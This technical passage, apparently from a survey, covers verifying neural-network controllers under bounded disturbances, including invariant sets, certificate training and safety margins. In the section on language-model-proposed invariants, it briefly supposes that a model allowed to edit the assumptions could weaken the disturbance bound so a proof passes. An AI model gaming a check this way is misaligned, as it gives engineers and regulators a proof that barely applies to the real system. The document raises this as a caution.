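A verifier can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory before finding a proof or a counterexample. The inductive step may hold by a margin too small for the verifier's bounds to prove it, or it may fail in a region that the search missed. An "unknown" result therefore does not mean that the system is probably safe, or that only a small part of S is unsafe.

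More time doesn't always help, because the algorithm may keep cutting forever, as Zhou and Tripakis point out. Noise is another reason it may not stop. The algorithm rejects a candidate S only if every possible next state from some piece lies outside S. In the tank network with W = 1.1, the next level from x = 10 can be anything from 7.9 to 10.1. The interval is not invariant, but every piece has some next levels inside it, so the algorithm never rejects the interval. A verifier that treats w as an input can find the counterexample x = 10, w = 1.1 directly.

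A "falsified" result shows that S is not an inductive invariant, but the controller may still be safe because the plant may never reach the counterexample state. The engineer can try another candidate invariant or retrain the network. Only a "verified" result completes the proof, and rounding errors in the verifier could make even that result wrong if the margin is thin.

### How fixed-horizon tools compare

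Reachability tools apply many of the same techniques over a fixed number of steps and need no candidate set. *Closing the Loop* analyses a graph in which 50 steps require 50 copies of the network and 50 separate disturbance inputs, whereas the inductive step requires one of each. The paper's program, CLIPPER, applies branch-and-bound to the whole graph and can split on either the network's units or the enclosures of the plant's equations.

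Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, give times for a mixed-integer method on three plants, each with three sizes of network:

| Plant | State variables | Steps | Forward analysis | With backward analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 2 to 3 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 260 to 409 s |
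| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

The last column covers proofs that the plant avoids the unsafe states, in which the final steps are computed backwards from those states. Forward analysis also proves that the plant reaches its goal. For the aircraft, making the network four times as large increased the time for forward analysis by only about 3 per cent.

The four programs in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues mostly avoid mixed-integer programming. CORA propagates curved zonotopes through the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and splits the set of starting states into smaller parts. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. immrax tracks intervals or polyhedra and treats the controller as reacting continuously, so its results don't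 cover what happens between control updates. The organisers ran all four on the same hardware but deliberately did not rank them.

The starting sets and disturbances in these benchmarks are often small. The simplified car starts within 0.05 of a given position in each direction, and its explicit disturbance is at most 0.0001. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead brakes with one fixed command, so the proof does not cover harder braking. A proof for one of these benchmarks therefore covers far fewer states and disturbances than an invariant for the same plant would need to.

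## Finding an invariant for a learned controller

A network verifier can check a candidate set S, but someone has to supply S. Guessing rarely works for a plant with four or more state variables and a trained network. If the engineer can still change the controller, training can adjust the network and S together until S is invariant under the controller. If the controller is fixed, as when a regulator examines a vendor's finished product, only S can change.

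### Training a controller together with its certificate

The usual approach describes S by an inequality V(x) ≤ ρ, where V is a second neural network. Training then looks for states and disturbances that break the inductive step and adjusts both networks to repair them. This is *counterexample-guided* training, and a typical version goes as follows:

1. Pick a box of states, and find the largest ρ for which the set V ≤ ρ fits inside it.
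2. Search the box for pairs (x, w) that violate the inductive step. Draw some at random, and find others by moving step by step in the direction that makes the violation larger.
3. Change the weights of both networks to reduce the violations, and keep the worst pairs for later rounds.
4. When several rounds turn up no violation, enlarge the box and repeat.
5. When the box stops growing, freeze both networks and run the network verifier. If it can't prove the inductive step, lower ρ and try again.

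Suppose the tank's network outputs -0.5 at x = 10, with W = 0.6. The worst next level is 10.1, so the violation is 0.1, and training changes the weights so that the pump drains harder there. The search in step 2 takes little compute but can miss violations, so the proof has to come from step 5. Training also needs a reward for keeping S large, because otherwise it can remove violations by shrinking S to almost nothing.

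Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, ran a loop of this kind with the solver dReal supplying the counterexamples. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used the gradient search during training because it takes less computation, and used α,β-CROWN for the final proof. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) points out that neither included external disturbances.

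### A pendulum with a disturbed motor

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) adds disturbances to the loop. The plant is a pendulum, 0.5 m long and weighing 0.15 kg, that a motor balances upright. The motor's torque limit of 0.75 N·m is barely enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. The disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.075 N·m, a tenth of that limit. The controller is a small network with a memory of two numbers, so the closed loop has four state variables.

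A separate experiment replaces the disturbance with a model error. The motor's actual torque may differ from the commanded torque u by up to 25 per cent, and the error may change over time. The verifier models the actual torque as u(1 + 0.25s), where s is an extra input between -1 and 1.

The table gives the area of starting angles and speeds that each method proved safe, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

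| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with model error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The matrix-inequality method puts simple bounds on either side of the sine in the pendulum's equation, the motor's torque limit and the network's units, then solves a semidefinite program. The area in the last row is 78 times as large with the disturbance and 10 times as large with the model error.

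Most of the 78-fold gain comes from the better verifier. The first two rows use the same controller and V, but the proved area is 51 times larger in the second because α,β-CROWN analyses the sine and the torque limit directly. Training both networks then adds 52 per cent. No experiment combined the disturbance with the model error, so the results don't show how large the proved region would be with both.

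The areas also depend on the controller's memory starting at a suitable value, because a starting angle and speed count as proved if at least one initial memory value puts the closed loop inside S.

### Disturbance bounds that depend on the state

A single number W can be larger than necessary in many states when the disturbance is strong only in some. Friction, for example, grows with speed. Wei and colleagues replace W with a known function of the state, W(x). In their pendulum, the disturbance is an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 N·m plus friction of 0.1 N·m for each radian per second. The total is at most 0.1 N·m at rest and 0.4 N·m at 3 radians per second, the highest speed they consider, so a constant bound would have to be 0.4 N·m everywhere.

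In the tank example, a disturbance bound W that varies with x gives a tighter result than a constant one. In continuous time, with the law u = -0.5x and V = x², the rate of change of V is at most -x² + 2|x|W. With a constant W = 0.6, this is negative only when |x| exceeds 1.2. If W is instead 0.1 + 0.25|x|, which is still 0.6 at x = 2, the rate is at most -0.5x² + 0.2|x|, which is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.4. For a start within 2 cm of the target, we can then prove that the error shrinks towards 0.4 cm instead of 1.2 cm.

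For plants with more state variables, the same calculation multiplies W(x) by the slope of V in the directions that the disturbance can push. The formula already includes the worst disturbance, so the verifier only has to search over states. Wei and colleagues require V to decrease everywhere in S outside a small ball around the target, which makes S invariant and brings the state close to the target.

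Their networks are *Lipschitz networks*, which are built to limit how steep the output can be. They use this limit to calculate bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, which give tighter estimates over each box of states. The slope limit restricts V very little, because multiplying V by a constant leaves the proof unchanged. A controller can't be rescaled this way, so its limit has to be high enough to allow strong corrections.

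| Plant | State variables | Disturbance | Time to prove that V decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.1 N·m plus friction | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a circle | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 0.02 N of friction | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.003 m/s² from wind | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N at the tip | 9.5 hours |

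These times are for the smallest version of V, on a graphics card. dReal did not finish the cart problem within 4 hours. α,β-CROWN finished this check only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds, and stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five.

The proved region covers 72 to 75 per cent of the pendulum's state space, depending on the size of V, compared with 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. The proved region for the cart covers about 5 per cent. The disturbances for the larger plants are also very small. The quadrotor's wind is 0.03 per cent of gravity, and the cart's motor can push with 80 N against friction of 0.02 N. The results therefore show that the method can handle six or eight state variables, but not that it can do so in realistic wind.

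Training began from a standard linear controller because random starting weights often failed on the larger plants. The proofs are in continuous time, so they assume the controller reacts at every instant.

### Choosing the set first and training the controller to fit

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) fix a polytope before training, then train the controller until the polytope is invariant. In continuous time, the state can leave a polytope only through one of its faces, so it is enough to show that, on every face and for every allowed disturbance, the state moves inwards or along the face.

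For a vehicle with position error p and speed v, a plain box can't pass this test. On the face p = 0.1, a vehicle with positive speed is moving out, and the controller can't change its speed instantly. The polytope therefore needs sloping faces. In one of their examples, the first vehicle in a row must satisfy

|p| ≤ 0.1, |v| ≤ 0.1, |p + v| ≤ 0.08.

At p = 0.1, the third condition requires v to be at most -0.02, so the vehicle is already moving back. On the face p + v = 0.08, v can be as high as 0.1, where the acceleration must be -0.1 or lower. The disturbance can weaken any commanded acceleration by 10 per cent, so the network must command about -0.111 or lower there.

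The program bounds the network and the plant on each face of the polytope and uses the sum of the violations as the training loss. A loss of zero proves that the polytope is invariant without a separate verification step, because the bounds cover every state on each face.

The number of faces grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, whereas the number of boxes in a full subdivision of the state space grows exponentially. With 28 vehicles and 56 state variables, training took 1,040 seconds after 478 seconds of setup. But this plant is unusually favourable because all the vehicles share one small network with six inputs, and each responds to only a few others. The disturbance also scales with the commanded acceleration, so unlike a gust of wind, it disappears when the network commands zero acceleration.

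The other example is a segway with three state variables, in which each of 11 physical parameters may be off by 2 per cent. Training and proof took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE, an earlier method that trains first and then checks samples along the boundary of S. But the proved set had about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's. The face test uses loose bounds to gain speed, and the polytope's shape can't adapt during training.

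### Finding a set for a fixed controller

The same face test works when the controller is fixed. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) applies it to two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network with two layers of 100 units steers the leader, and the other vehicle follows using a simple hand-designed law.

They first simulate the closed loop without disturbances until it comes to rest, then approximate its behaviour near that point by a linear system. Errors in the linear system die out independently along certain natural directions. A box with its edges along those directions, which is a slanted box (*parallelotope*) in the original coordinates, is a good candidate for the invariant. Proving that the first candidate was invariant took 0.38 seconds.

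The program then moves all the faces at once, each at the worst-case speed the bounds allow there. This produces a sequence of smaller invariant sets inside the first. Running the same calculation backwards in time produces larger sets, until the face test fails. Computing all 93 nested sets took 40 seconds.

The disturbance was an acceleration of at most 0.005, while the controller could command up to 20. The first set also included only leader positions within 0.06 of its resting point, although the leader's network had learned to steer around obstacles several units away. The proof therefore covers how the vehicles hold their position at the end of a trip, but not how they avoid obstacles on the way.

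### Reshaping the state space

Some stable plants have no invariant box in any linear coordinates. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target and brings it 20 per cent closer. Each corner of the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1], centred on the target, is 1.41 from the centre. One step moves it onto an axis at a distance of 1.13, which is outside the square. No other rectangle centred on the target is invariant either, but a disc of radius 1 is.

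A change of coordinates that bends the disc into a square would make the square invariant, and a verifier that accepts only boxes could then check it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a network to find such coordinates. It is an *invertible network*, which means that every point in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one original state. The controller stays fixed, and so does the candidate set, which is always the cube from -1 to 1 in the new coordinates. Training changes only the map between the two spaces:

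1. Take points inside the cube and on its surface, along with points from a gradient search for violations.
2. Convert each point to an original state, run the closed loop for three steps, and convert the results back.
3. Adjust the map to penalise any result outside a cube 0.5 per cent smaller.
4. When the violations disappear, ask α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in the cube is back in the cube after one step.

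If the proof succeeds, converting the cube back gives an invariant in the original state space, usually with a curved boundary.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 45 controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart balancing a pole, and 5 for a vertical-takeoff aircraft. The method found an invariant for all 45. The baseline, Yang and colleagues' method with the controller frozen, found none, but freezing the controller removes half of what that method was designed to adjust.

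The plant equations in all 45 tests contain no disturbance, so the proofs hold only for W = 0 and don't cover wind or even slight model errors. In principle, a disturbance could be included by making w another input to the final check. In the rotating example, the disc would remain invariant under any disturbance of magnitude up to 0.2. But the training requires a margin of only half a per cent, so it does not favour sets that remain invariant under sizeable disturbances.

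The aircraft's invariants look especially fragile. Their volume is between 0.008 and 0.013, compared with 51.2 for the region the experts wanted. They extend about as far as that region in some directions but fill only about 0.3 per cent of the smallest box around them, so they must be thin in some direction. A small push that way would carry the state out. The pendulum's sets came closer to the desired size, with a typical volume of 1.3 against 1.8.

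A regulator would also have to check that the invariant contains the required starting states and no unsafe states. The experiments measured whether the method found an invariant, how long the search took, and how large and well centred the invariant was, but they did not test these two conditions.

### Induction over several steps

Sometimes the engineer can keep a simple candidate and strengthen the induction. In *k-induction*, the engineer assumes that k consecutive states satisfy the property, rather than just the current one, and proves that the next state does too. The engineer must also check that the property holds in the first k states from every starting state.

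The statement that the tank's level error is never between 3 and 5 cm failed ordinary induction because of unreachable states such as 5.5. If the error starts at zero and W = 0.6, the condition |x| ≤ 10 is already invariant, so we can add it. Above 5 cm, the pump removes 1 cm per step and the disturbance adds back at most 0.6, so the error falls by at least 0.4 cm. Starting from 10 cm, it can stay above the band for at most 13 consecutive readings before entering it. If 14 consecutive states avoid the band, they must all lie below it, and the error can't climb into the band from there, so the statement is 14-inductive.

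The crosswind proof of Daggitt and colleagues follows a similar pattern with k = 2. Two consecutive positions determine the car's sideways drift, up to the effect of the wind, and if both are on the road, the next one is too.

Using k consecutive states makes the query larger, because the verifier has to analyse k copies of the network and k separate disturbances, much as in a fixed-horizon analysis. A larger disturbance bound can also increase k. With W = 0.9, the tank's level may fall by as little as 0.1 cm per step, and the same proof needs more than 50 consecutive states. Finding the single stronger condition |x| ≤ 2W would avoid the larger query.

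### Unions of boxes

Another way to relax the search is to build S from many small boxes, which together can approximate almost any shape. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this for plants whose equations include a network. Such a network often supplies a *residual*, a learned correction to a simpler physical model.

The program starts with the whole safe set as one box. It keeps a box if a single input sends every state in it into the remaining boxes. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and tries again, discarding boxes that fail at the smallest permitted size. When a pass changes nothing, the union of the remaining boxes is a controlled invariant set. This is the set iteration used for hand-designed controllers, except that its approximation errs toward excluding states and it always terminates.

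Searching for an input is the difficult part, because there are infinitely many to try. The program encloses the next state between bounds that are linear in the input. As the input varies, the enclosure can start or stop fitting inside the union of boxes only when one of these bounds crosses an edge of a box. These crossings divide the inputs into finitely many regions, so the program needs to test only one input from each.

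A second calculation finds states from which every input eventually leads out of the safe set. The result divides the state space into three parts: states proved to be inside the largest controlled invariant set, states proved to be outside it, and undetermined states. Smaller boxes reduce the undetermined part but take longer. For a vehicle moving through a turbulent flow modelled by a network with three layers of 256 units, the run time rose from 80 seconds on a grid of 1,024 cells per side to 2,056 seconds on one of 4,096.

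These proofs also leave out disturbances, including the learned model's error. The flow network's speed error was typically about 0.019, while the vehicle's control inputs went up to 0.5. To cover the model's error, the engineer would have to find its maximum over the whole region and enlarge every enclosure accordingly.

To prove a particular learned controller safe, the program would have to use that controller's range of outputs on each box instead of searching for an input. This could shrink the union but not enlarge it.

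### Candidates from language models

A language model can also propose the candidate invariant. Given the plant's equations, it suggests a formula, such as p ≥ c²/(2B) for the car, which an SMT solver or a proof assistant such as Lean then checks. If the check fails, the language model gets the counterexample and tries again. Su and colleagues use this kind of loop for digital circuits, where the language model suggests a further condition after each counterexample to induction.

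A wrong suggestion wastes only time, because the checker doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. But the engineer has to settle the theorem statement, including its assumptions, before the search begins. If the language model may also edit the assumptions, it could make the proof easier by writing W = 0.06 instead of 0.6, and the checker would correctly accept a theorem that barely applies to the real tank.

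This method works better for plants with short equations than for trained networks. A formula derived from the car's equations can describe when braking is still possible, but it contains no information about the network's thousands of weights. The engineer still needs a network verifier to show that the controller brakes in time.

### When the search finds nothing

Every safe closed loop has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. If a search fails on a safe loop, the method couldn't find a suitable set or couldn't prove that it was invariant. The invariant may have a shape that the chosen boxes, polytopes or functions can't represent. Training may have stalled, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that their face test is exact for a box if the bounds are exact, but practical bounds usually aren't, so a box that fails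 the test may still be invariant.

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the baseline found no invariant for any of 45 controllers, although all of them had one. In the pendulum study by Junnarkar and colleagues, the matrix-inequality method proved a controller safe on an area of 0.16, while another verifier proved the same controller safe on an area of 8.2.

Showing that a controller is unsafe requires either a permitted starting state and a sequence of allowed disturbances that together lead to an unsafe state, or a proof that no controller could succeed. If a required starting state lies in the region that Ye and colleagues prove to be outside the largest controlled invariant set, no controller for that model can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely. No controller can succeed for the tank with W = 1.1 either.

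## What a proof still guarantees when the disturbance bound is wrong

All the proofs so far assume that every disturbance stays within W, so they guarantee nothing once a disturbance exceeds it. The plant may still be safe, because the inequality behind a proof often has some margin that can absorb part of the excess.

Suppose an engineer assumes W = 0.6 for the tank, but the disturbances reach 0.9. If the engineer proved that [-10, 10] is invariant, the conclusion is still true. The worst next level from the edge is 9.9 instead of 9.6, so the proof would also have succeeded with the correct bound. If the engineer proved that [-1.2, 1.2] is invariant, the proof had no margin, and the level can approach 1.8. The tank doesn't overflow in either case, but anyone who relied on the level staying within 1.2 cm was relying on a false conclusion.

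### The energy budget

Some proofs include a formula for what happens beyond the assumed bound. An example is the inequality from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that we met earlier:

V(next state) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + v,

where v is the most that a disturbance can add to V in one step. If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 - κ)ρ + v at the next step, which is no more than ρ exactly when v ≤ κρ. The set V ≤ ρ is then invariant. If we think of V as an energy, κρ is the *energy budget* for each step.

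With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the budget is 0.1. Suppose the disturbance can actually add as much as 0.12 per step. From V = 1, the next value can be 1.02, so the original set V ≤ 1 is no longer invariant. But the larger set V ≤ 1.2 is invariant by the same inequality, because 0.12/0.1 = 1.2. If V starts at zero and the disturbance adds 0.12 at every step, V can pass 1 at the 18th step and then approach 1.2 without exceeding it.

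This argument works only if the inequality holds at every state with V ≤ 1.2 and for every disturbance up to the new size. A verifier that checked only states with V ≤ 1 has not established this. The states with V between 1 and 1.2 must also be safe.

The tank shows how the argument can fail. Let V = |x|/10, so that V = 1 at the edge of the safe interval. The hand-designed law removes at least a tenth of the error whenever |x| ≤ 10, so κ = 0.1. A disturbance of W adds W/10 to V, so the budget of 0.1 corresponds to W = 1. If W = 1.2, the worst-case level goes from 10 cm to 10.2 to 10.4 and keeps rising. The formula would give a limit of 12 cm, which might be acceptable in a tank with higher walls, but it depends on an inequality that fails above 10 cm, where the pump's 1 cm per step is less than a tenth of the error.

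To protect against an underestimated bound, an engineer can therefore verify the inequality on a larger set and for larger disturbances than the main theorem needs. This takes more computing time, but it shows how far the formula applies.

### Safe sets that grow with the disturbance

A closed loop is *input-to-state stable* if a bounded disturbance can keep the state no farther from its target than a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance. Applying the energy inequality repeatedly gives a bound of this kind. After k steps, V is at most (1 - κ)ᵏ times its starting value, plus v/κ. The first term shrinks toward zero as k grows, leaving v/κ for as long as the disturbance lasts.

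*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines a similar property for safety. Let h be a barrier function that is at most zero inside the invariant set. The set is *input-to-state safe* if, under any disturbance of size at most d, a state that starts in the set always satisfies h ≤ γ(d), where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The invariant set therefore grows with d, and it equals the original set when d = 0.

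For the barrier condition with a constant λ, if h changes at a rate of at most -λh + ι(d), where ι(d) is the most that the disturbance can contribute, then γ(d) = ι(d)/λ. At that level the two terms cancel, so h can't rise any further.

Some safe controllers lack this property. In an example from Kolathaya and Ames, x changes at the rate -x + x²u, and the safe states are those with x ≤ 2. The input u = 0 is safe because x then decreases whenever it is positive. With a constant disturbance of 1 added to the input, the rate at x = 2 becomes -2 + 4 = 2, and x grows faster and faster, without limit. If x starts at or below 2, it stays there under disturbances up to 0.5, but a larger constant disturbance makes x grow without limit from x = 2.

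Kolathaya and Ames repair the controller by setting u = -x², which pushes back hardest where the disturbance has the most effect. The rate of change of x is then -x - x⁴ + x²d. Since x²d - x⁴ is never more than d²/4, their formula with λ = 1 gives the invariant set x ≤ 2 + d²/4, or x ≤ 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This formula is conservative, because the rate at x = 2 is -18 + 4d, so the original set x ≤ 2 remains invariant under any disturbance up to 4.5.

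The general result usually holds only locally. If the disturbance is too large, the enlarged set extends beyond the region where the barrier condition holds, and the theorem no longer applies. Kolathaya and Ames also point out that an enlarged set may reach far into the unsafe region, so its invariance may have little practical use. The engineer should therefore place the boundary h = 0 inside the true limit and check that h = γ(d) is still acceptable.

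### A threshold for the original set

The largest disturbance under which the original set stays invariant is often more useful to know. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) gives a controller condition for which this threshold is explicit. Let y measure how strongly the control input affects h at the current state. A disturbance of size d that adds to the input can raise the rate of change of h by at most yd. The condition requires the controller to lower that rate by an extra γ₁y + γ₂y², where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants the engineer chooses.

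The net effect of the disturbance is then at most (d - γ₁)y - γ₂y². If d ≤ γ₁, this is never positive, so the original set remains invariant. If d is larger, the expression is at most (d - γ₁)²/(4γ₂), and the invariant set becomes

h ≤ (d - γ₁)²/(4λγ₂).

For example, if γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the original set remains invariant under any disturbance up to 0.6. The limit on h rises to 0.08 at d = 1 and to 0.32 at d = 1.4.

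With only the quadratic term, the formula enlarges the set for any disturbance above zero. With only the linear term, the original set is safe up to d = γ₁, but there is no guarantee for larger disturbances. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that the engineer can design the controller without an estimate of d and needs one only to calculate which set is invariant.

However, the controller must be able to supply the extra input. If inputs are unlimited, every barrier function can satisfy the stronger condition, but real actuators have limits, and a disturbance that exceeds them can cause a sudden failure.

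### The cliff at the pump's limit

As W rises towards 1, the tank's smallest invariant interval grows and the margin at the edge of [-10, 10] shrinks. Both changes are steady, so they give little warning that no invariant interval exists above W = 1.

The table compares the tank with the plant that doubles its error at every step, where the next error is 2x + u + w and |u| ≤ 1. For that plant, [-c, c] is a controlled invariant set if W ≤ c ≤ 1 - W. The lower limit applies because the controller can't cancel the new disturbance, and the upper limit applies because the pump must be strong enough to offset the doubling. No c satisfies both limits once W exceeds 0.5.

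| W | Tank: smallest invariant interval | Tank: margin at the edge of [-10, 10] | Doubling plant: largest controlled invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [-0.4, 0.4] | 0.8 | [-0.8, 0.8] |
| 0.4 | [-0.8, 0.8] | 0.6 | [-0.6, 0.6] |
| 0.5 | [-1, 1] | 0.5 | [-0.5, 0.5] |
| 0.6 | [-1.2, 1.2] | 0.4 | none |
| 1 | [-2, 2] | 0 | none |
| 1.01 | none | -0.01 | none |

A test can easily miss the tank's failure when w is just above the threshold. Suppose the tank starts at zero error and w is 1.01 at every step. After seven steps, the error is just above 2 cm and the pump is running at full power. From then on, the level rises by 0.01 cm per step, and it first leaves the safe set at step 807. A 500-step test ends with an error of 6.9 cm and no violation, although someone who looked at the trend would see the steady rise.

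The threshold depends on how unstable the plant is. If the next error is ax + u + w, with a at least 1 and |u| ≤ 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of W = 1/a, as long as the safe set is large enough. For linear plants with many state variables, Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for the disturbance sizes above which no controller can keep the state in the safe set. For unstable plants, the threshold depends mainly on how fast the instability grows, while for stable plants the shapes of the safe set and the input limits matter more. They also apply these results to cyberattacks. If an attacker can add a large enough disturbance to the control signal, the operator can't keep the plant safe even after detecting the attack.

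### A car with weaker brakes than assumed

For the braking car, the error may make a collision unavoidable long before anyone notices it. Suppose the proof assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and it can only brake at 4 m/s². The gap is 45 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s. Under the model, the car needs 40 m to stop, so the state lies inside the invariant with 5 m to spare.

The car actually needs 50 m to stop. If it brakes fully at once, the square of its speed after 45 m is 400 - 2 × 4 × 45 = 40, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. No controller could prevent the collision by braking, because the wrong bound had already allowed the car to get too close.

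The 5 m of margin covers a braking power as low as 4.44 m/s². Just below that value, the impact speed rises steeply, reaching 2 m/s at 4.4 m/s² and 3.6 m/s at 4.3 m/s².

### One large gust, a steady excess and a total budget

A disturbance can exceed its bound once or many times, and the maximum disturbance alone doesn't show which happened. In the tank with W = 0.6, if the error is within 1.2 cm, the pump first reduces it to at most 0.6 cm, so a single push of 9.4 cm still leaves the level within the safe interval. The theorem for [-10, 10] then applies again from the new state. If the disturbances are back within 0.6, the error falls by at least 0.4 cm per step and is at most 2 cm after 20 steps. The tank can then withstand another push of 9 cm.

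A disturbance almost ten times larger than the pump's limit is therefore harmless if it is rare, but a steady disturbance 1 per cent above the limit eventually makes the tank overflow. After a large disturbance, safety depends on whether the state is still in the invariant and how much time it has to recover before the next one.

A bound on the total disturbance over all time describes rare gusts better than a bound on each gust. Applying the energy inequality at each step shows that V never exceeds its starting value plus the total the disturbance adds. If V starts at 0.4 and the limit is 1, the disturbance can add a total of 0.6 in any pattern. It could even add all 0.6 in one step, six times the 0.1 allowed per step, provided that the inequality holds for a disturbance that large.

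*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) builds a safety filter on this idea. For each state, it defines J as the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure while a fixed fallback controller is running. If J is at least D, the system can survive any disturbance with a total below D under the fallback. The filter lets the main controller run while J is above D and otherwise switches to the fallback. For the tank at zero error, with the hand-designed law as the fallback, J is 10 cm. The smallest disturbance that causes an overflow is a single push, because spreading the same total over several steps gives the pump time to remove some of it.

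In one simulation by So and colleagues, brief pushes exceeded the size that a conventional robust filter assumed, but their total stayed within D, as the new filter requires. As the theory predicts, the runs shown with the conventional filter included collisions, and those with the new filter did not. The new filter's guarantee applies only to the exact J, but the experiments used an unverified neural approximation.

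Steady wind eventually exceeds any fixed bound on the total disturbance. A constant disturbance of 0.6 cm per step adds up to more than 10 cm after 17 steps, although the tank's error never exceeds 1.2 cm. A bound on each disturbance covers this case for unlimited time.

### Reporting the largest tolerable disturbance

Someone who learns only that a proof succeeded at W = 0.6 can't tell whether it would fail at 0.61 or at 6. Reporting the largest W for which the proof succeeds, along with the set S it applies to, is more informative.

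Finding this value is straightforward when S and the controller are fixed, because invariance for one W implies invariance for every smaller one. The engineer can use *bisection*, which starts with a W that passes and one that fails, tests the value halfway between them, and repeats on the half that contains the change from pass to fail. Junnarkar and colleagues keep the disturbance bound fixed and use bisection to find the largest level ρ at which V ≤ ρ passes. At each level, they first run a quick gradient search for a counterexample, and they run the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only if the search finds none. The same program could instead keep ρ fixed and vary W.

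The result should include both the largest W that the verifier proved and the smallest W at which a search found a counterexample. The largest W for which the guarantee holds lies between them. Junnarkar and colleagues report a similar gap in area for the pendulum with a disturbed motor. After they trained the controller and V together, the gradient search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier proved a region of area 12.5.

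If the disturbance is simply added to the next state, bisection may be unnecessary. For the tank network with two units, the next level is at most 9.05 + W, as shown earlier, so the network is safe for W up to 0.95.

The formulas of Trodden and colleagues can give a different kind of upper limit. For example, if they rule out every controller at W = 2, there is no point in looking for a better proof or network above 2. The formulas give sufficient but not necessary conditions for impossibility, so a W below their limit may still be impossible.

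### The cost of an overstated bound

Choosing a very large W because an underestimate can be dangerous may make a proof impossible. Even when a proof still exists, overestimating W can restrict where the plant may start. For the doubling plant, raising W from 0.1 to 0.4 shrinks the largest controlled invariant set from [-0.9, 0.9] to [-0.6, 0.6], so the plant may no longer start at 0.8.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, measured how much allowing for model error slowed a simulated robot as it drove through a maze. A safety filter limited how quickly the robot could approach the edge of the safe set, and subtracted a fixed margin from its predictions to allow for the error. With no margin, the robot took 48.7 seconds and broke the limit at a measured rate of 24.9 per cent. With the largest margin,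 it never broke the limit but took 54.4 seconds, about 12 per cent longer. Breaking the limit doesn't necessarily mean a collision, since the robot may still be some distance from the edge.

An engineer can also overstate uncertainty by bounding related quantities separately. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safe states lie between -1 and 1, and a sensor shows only that the state is between 0.95 and 1.05. The plant's own motion and the effect of the control input both depend on the state, and the input's effect changes direction at 1. If we bound these two quantities separately, we have to allow for combinations that no single state can produce, and no input satisfies the barrier condition. Yet the input u = 2 satisfies it at every possible state, because it pushes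 the state up when it is below 1 and down when it is above.

*From Space to Time* (2025) explains why preparing certificates for several bounds and switching to whichever matches current conditions, to avoid a large constant W, can be unsafe when the disturbance varies from place to place. Each certificate assumes that its bound will continue to hold. Suppose the doubling plant is at x = 0.9, which is safe for W = 0.1. If the disturbance then rises to 0.4, the next error can be 1.2 even with the best input, and from there no input can stop the error from growing. Switching to the certificate for 0.4 when the disturbance rises is too late, because 0.9 is outside its set.

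### Networks trained at one disturbance bound

A network may have no margin beyond the W used in training, because training usually penalises only violations at that value. Suppose the tank's network is trained at W = 0.6 and outputs -0.6 at x = 10. The worst next level is exactly 10, so training has no violation to penalise. The hand-designed law outputs -1 there, which leaves a margin of 0.4 cm. If W is really 0.61, the inductive step for [-10, 10] fails for the network but still holds for the hand-designed law.

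Searching for the largest set can make the proof more sensitive to an error in the disturbance bound. Junnarkar and colleagues enlarge the set until the verifier can barely prove it at the chosen bound, which leaves little margin. The enlarged set is the right one for identifying which starting states are safe at that bound, but a slightly larger disturbance may break the proof near the set's edge. An engineer who is unsure of W can accept a smaller set, or train and verify at a larger W than the data suggest.

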